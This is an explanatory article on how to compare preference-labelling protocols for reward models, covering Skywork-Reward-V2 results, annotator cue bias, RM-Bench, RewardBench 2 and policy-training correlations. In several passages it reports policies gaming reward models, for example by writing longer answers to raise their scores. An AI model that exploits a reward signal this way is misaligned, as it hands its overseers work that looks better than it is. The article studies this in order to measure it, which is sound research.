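Many teams collect preference labels to train a reward model, so they can judge a new protocol by how well a model trained on its labels performs. They train one reward model on each protocol's labels, then test all the models on the same questions with trusted answers. The result does not depend on agreement between annotators. In 2025, researchers at Skywork AI compared three protocols this way.

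### How labels train a reward model

A reward model reads a question and an answer and produces a score, r. For two answers A and B to the same question, the scores imply a probability that an annotator will prefer A:

P(A preferred) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two.

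Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. When an annotator has chosen answer A over answer B, the penalty is log(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the model's score. The penalty is 0.13 if A scores two points higher than B and 2.13 if A scores two points lower. It is the same whether or not the annotator's choice was right, so if annotators tend to choose longer answers, scoring longer answers higher will reduce the penalty.

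Teams use a finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a question and the team keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A team can test a reward model on pairs of answers, on best-of-N selection, or by training a policy with it. Training a policy comes closest to showing what most teams want to know, but it takes much more computing time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that takes about eight minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters, whereas each of the paper's reinforcement learning runs took two days on 16 processors.

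### What guidance and search tools added

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model trained on a small filtered set of preference pairs. They had people label more pairs under three protocols. In the first, annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also saw notes written by language models. These notes described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and the qualities a user would want, and they included a guideline for judging that pair.

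The third was the team's full protocol. Annotators followed detailed rules for each type of task and could use search engines and language models, but could not leave the decision to a language model. They had to search when a task involved checking facts, and had to have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question.

| Labels added to the training data | Average benchmark score | Gain |
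|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| Bare comparison | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Comparison with notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators used all three protocols, so differences between people can't explain the results. The researchers gave them a different set of pairs for each protocol so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. The three sets had similar mixes of tasks. Before the experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on each set, and the scores differed by at most 0.6 points.

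That difference is larger than the 0.4-point gain from bare comparison, so the choice of pairs could account for the whole gain. Extra training data might also raise the score, whoever labels it. In another of the team's experiments, a first batch of extra pairs with their original labels raised the score from 70.0 to 70.5. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that bare comparison by people improved the labels. The notes added another 0.7 points, slightly more than the initial difference between sets. The step to the full protocol added 2.1 points, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of pairs or the extra data.

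Liu and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars for this experiment, but their other results give some idea of how much scores vary. As they added more pairs with the original labels, the score rose by as much as 1.5 points and fell by as much as 0.5 from one batch to the next. In a separate experiment, human annotation raised the score by 2.3 points. If those annotators followed the full protocol, as seems likely, its gain was 2.3 points on those pairs and 3.2 on another set.

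The full protocol changes several things at once, so its gain can't be attributed to search alone. Annotators discarded pairs when they could not tell which answer was better, and tools may have changed which pairs they kept. For objective questions, a language model also judged each answer in advance, which could anchor annotators. Copying language models probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since filtering by language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points. But annotators could consult models with search, which may judge better.

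The benchmarks might favour annotators who consult language models. Liu and colleagues don't list the benchmarks behind this average, but one they use elsewhere, RMB, takes its labels from GPT-4's ratings, with some human checking. If annotators adopt a language model's habits, a reward model trained on their labels could score higher on such a test without being more accurate. Separate scores for questions with checkable answers would help rule this out.

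### Why held-out accuracy misleads

Testing each reward model on held-out labels from its own protocol, rather than on outside benchmarks, can make a worse protocol look better.

In the earlier model of a shared cue, annotators follow the cue on a share s of pairs, where it is right 60% of the time, and judge the rest on content, where each annotator is right 75% of the time. Suppose the cue is just as reliable on the content pairs, and a reward model always gives the higher score to the answer the cue favours. The reward model matches every label on the cue pairs. On the content pairs it matches 55% of labels, because it and the annotator are both right 45% of the time (0.6 × 0.75) and both wrong 10% of the time (0.4 × 0.25). If s = 0.8, the reward model predicts 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 91% of the labels, though it picks the better answer only 60% of the time.

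If a new protocol cuts s to 0.2, a reward model that always picks the better answer will match 60% of labels on the cue pairs and 75% on the rest, or 72% overall.

| | Old labels (s = 0.8) | New labels (s = 0.2) | Independent test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that only follows the cue | 91% | 64% | 60% |
| Reward model that always picks the better answer | 63% | 72% | 100% |

With enough data, training on the old labels would produce something like the first reward model, and training on the new labels would produce something like the second. Held-out accuracy would fall from 91% to 72%, and the team might abandon a protocol that had fixed the problem. Testing each reward model on the other protocol's labels would not help the team choose, because the first would score 64% and the second 63%.

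When the cue favours the worse answer, annotators still choose the better one with probability (1 − s)p, where p is the accuracy of their own judgement. If this probability is above a half, a reward model predicts the labels best by picking the better answer. That requires s to be below 1 − 1/(2p), which is a third when p = 0.75. Random mistakes then average out, so the reward model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. If s is above this threshold, more labels of the same kind only train the reward model to follow the cue more closely.

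Both protocols therefore need the same test set, with labels that come from neither protocol, such as a gold set made by experts. The team should also use the same starting model, training settings and number of pairs for each protocol, so that only the labels and the annotators' time differ.

Some of the evidence from Liu and colleagues does not meet this standard. They relabelled their gold pairs using other methods and counted how often the results matched the original labels. People without language model tools matched 81% of labels on objective questions, and language models that saw similar gold-labelled pairs as examples matched 93%. Annotators with access to language models had made the gold labels, so the comparison measures how well each method reproduces the full protocol, including its mistakes.

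Malik and colleagues rely more on answers that someone can check. One part of their benchmark adds an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checks which answer obeys it. In another part, they checked every mathematical answer by hand. But for factual accuracy, they had two language models judge the answers and discarded roughly 30% of the items because the two disagreed. A mistake that both models made would pass this filter, just as annotators' shared mistakes remain when a team drops disputed items.

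The factual part also contained errors that a language model had been asked to make. Reward models detected these more easily than errors that arose naturally, so a test with only planted errors would have been too easy.

### Tests that set style against substance

An average score can hide a reward model's dependence on style. The RM-Bench benchmark exposes this dependence with pairs of answers that differ slightly in content, sometimes by a single word that introduces a factual error. In the easy version, the correct answer also has the more polished style. In the normal version, the styles match. In the hard version, the wrong answer is more polished.

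A reward model that looked only at style would score 100% on the easy version, 50% on the normal one and 0% on the hard one. The table compares these scores with those of four real reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. They trained the new Skywork models on their curated data.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style only (hypothetical) | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Older Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
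| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| New Skywork model, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| New Skywork model, 8 billion | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

All four real models score about 90% or more on the easy version. On the hard version, one does worse than chance and another scores 86.5%. The difference between the two new models also shows that good labels aren't enough, since both learned from the same data.

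This kind of test would best show whether a protocol has weakened a shared cue. If annotators with search tools rely less on polish, their reward model should improve most on the hard version. The published results for the three Skywork protocols give only an average, so they can't confirm this. A team should also report results on the easy version, because a reward model that had learned to penalize polished answers would do well on the hard version and badly on the easy one. The test covers only the aspects of style that its designers varied.

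### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection is harder than comparing two answers because a single bad answer with too high a score can be chosen over all the good ones. Suppose a reward model ranks a good answer above a bad one 90% of the time, and its scores for good and bad answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. It will pick one good answer among three bad ones 78% of the time, and one among 15 bad ones 53% of the time.

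RewardBench 2 uses one good answer and three bad ones for most of its questions, while its predecessor used pairs. This difference helps explain why reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, though its questions are also harder.

Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts practical results. They had a language model write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and used each of 113 reward models to choose among the answers. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. The correlation was highest for the factual part of the benchmark, which suggests that the labels from two language models were good enough to be useful.

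The researchers used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got so many right that the choice between answers hardly mattered. A team that runs this test with a strong model might wrongly conclude that two protocols produce equally good labels.

*ToolRM* (2025) reports a similar result for language models that call external software tools. Across 11 reward models, scores on a specialised benchmark had an average correlation of 0.84 with the results of choosing among 32 answers. The correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the answers.

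Correlations this high partly reflect the wide range of reward models in each study. They show that a benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones, but a team comparing two protocols usually has to choose between two similar reward models. The team can compare those by running best-of-N itself. It needs to generate the answers only once, because it can use both reward models to select from the same set.

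### When gains on one benchmark don't carry over

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one on chat, safety and reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed about the same.

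QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4 on RewardBench and RM-Mistral-7B scores 80.9, but QRM-Gemma-2-27B does worse on five of the six newer benchmarks in the full results. On a large set of real users' choices between chatbot answers, it scores 52.3, barely better than guessing, while RM-Mistral-7B scores 61.8. INF-ORM scores 95.1 on RewardBench and beats RM-Mistral-7B on all six newer benchmarks, so a high RewardBench score isn't a bad sign in itself.

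One likely reason is that developers tuned their models to a widely followed benchmark. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of their benchmark matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for ones they had trained themselves, which also suggests such tuning.

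The same caution applies to NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. In NVIDIA's own tests, a reward model trained on it scored almost 23 points higher on RewardBench than one trained on its predecessor. When Liu and colleagues trained reward models on versions of both datasets with a single method, HelpSteer2 scored 83.7 and its predecessor 78.8. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the scores were 63.6 and 61.7. HelpSteer2 still led, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the base model, the training method and the test.

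### From benchmark scores to trained policies

A benchmark is useful to most teams only if it predicts the quality of the policies trained with the reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies.

Liu and colleagues report in their appendix that they trained two language models with each of four reward models. The results show which benchmark scores were informative, but they don't compare the three protocols, because these are finished reward models. The last two columns give the trained language model's average score on four chatbot benchmarks.

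| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, 8 billion | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, 27 billion | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New Skywork, 4 billion | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New Skywork, 8 billion | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

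The older 8-billion-parameter model and the new 4-billion-parameter model score nearly the same on RewardBench. Yet reinforcement learning with the older model made the Llama policy slightly worse, while the new model improved it by five points. The average of seven benchmarks ranked all four reward models correctly for both policies, but four models are too few to prove that it always will.

Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, all starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 figures below come from a different set of tests, so they can't be compared directly with the policy scores.

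| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with a matching base model and prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Five with a different base model or prompts | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The benchmark correctly identified the weak reward models, which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed labels. But among the nine reward models in the first row, a gap of nearly 19 points on the benchmark made almost no difference to the policy. The researchers reported the best version of each policy across several training points and settings, which may have evened out the results. A reward model whose policy deteriorates late in training would lose little in this comparison.

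In the last row, the order is exactly reversed. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, was the best of all 17 at choosing among 16 answers but raised the policy by only 0.4 points. These five reward models either came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. This is another reason for a team comparing protocols to keep everything but the labels the same. It also means that a real improvement in labels, such as the 3.2 points from Skywork's full protocol, might not improve a policy at all.

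Under the shared-cue model, a reward model may rank pairs well and still train a policy badly. Suppose it adds one fixed amount to an answer's score for being better and another for being favoured by the cue. To fit the labels after the protocol change (s = 0.2), it must add 0.90 for quality and 0.49 for the cue. It ranks every pair correctly because quality adds more. But if the cue is length and the score rises in proportion to the length advantage, a worse answer with twice the usual advantage will outscore a better one (0.98 against 0.90). Ordinary test pairs include few such answers, but reinforcement learning pushes a policy to write them.

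*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports something similar from training one policy with reward models of several sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers. With the 72-billion-parameter model, answer lengths stayed much more stable and the policy did better, even on a benchmark score that adjusts for style. Higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better policies, and the report gives more weight to weaknesses that a policy can exploit than to those scores.

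Ranking accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some mistakes are harmless or even helpful in reinforcement learning. For example, if a policy almost never writes either of two answers, it hardly matters which one scores higher. Versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by their likely harm were usually better at predicting how well the trained policy would perform, though the correlation could still be weak.

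Benchmarks that resemble the intended use have been better at predicting how well policies perform. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation between policies trained with 17 reward models, while scores on the study's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test of individual users' preferences predicts policy performance better than other benchmarks do. In both cases, the people who built the benchmark also chose how to judge the policies, so an outside check would be more convincing.

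*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracy on three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policies they trained. On one benchmark, a measure that also checked the reasons correlated at 0.95 with policy quality. Accuracy on that benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76%, which leaves little room for any correlation, but the second measure still separated the models. It presumably penalised models that picked the right answer by following a surface cue.

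### Training on the pairs that people agree about

If agreement were a good sign of useful labels, training on the pairs with the most agreement should produce a better policy. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking figure in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). For each pair of video clips, 50 people chose which better showed the figure standing, walking or running. The researchers trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs, or the 100 with the lowest. A policy score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained on the simulator's own measure of success.

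| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Low agreement was a bad sign on all three tasks, but selecting for high agreement was worse than choosing at random on two of them. People probably agree most about pairs where one clip is obviously better, and a reward model trained only on those pairs learns little about close decisions. The comparison covers a single early round of labelling, and about a quarter of the pairs in the highest and lowest groups were the same, so the measured differences are approximate. Still, the results give teams good reason to test a filter that removes disputed pairs before adopting it.

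Agreement also rose, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round of training to 0.45 in the last. But over the same rounds, policies trained on people's labels went from better to worse than those trained on the simulator's labels. On the walking task, the majority's choices matched the simulator's less often in the last two rounds, when agreement was among its highest. The figure trained on people's labels learned to run instead of walk, with both feet off the ground at once.
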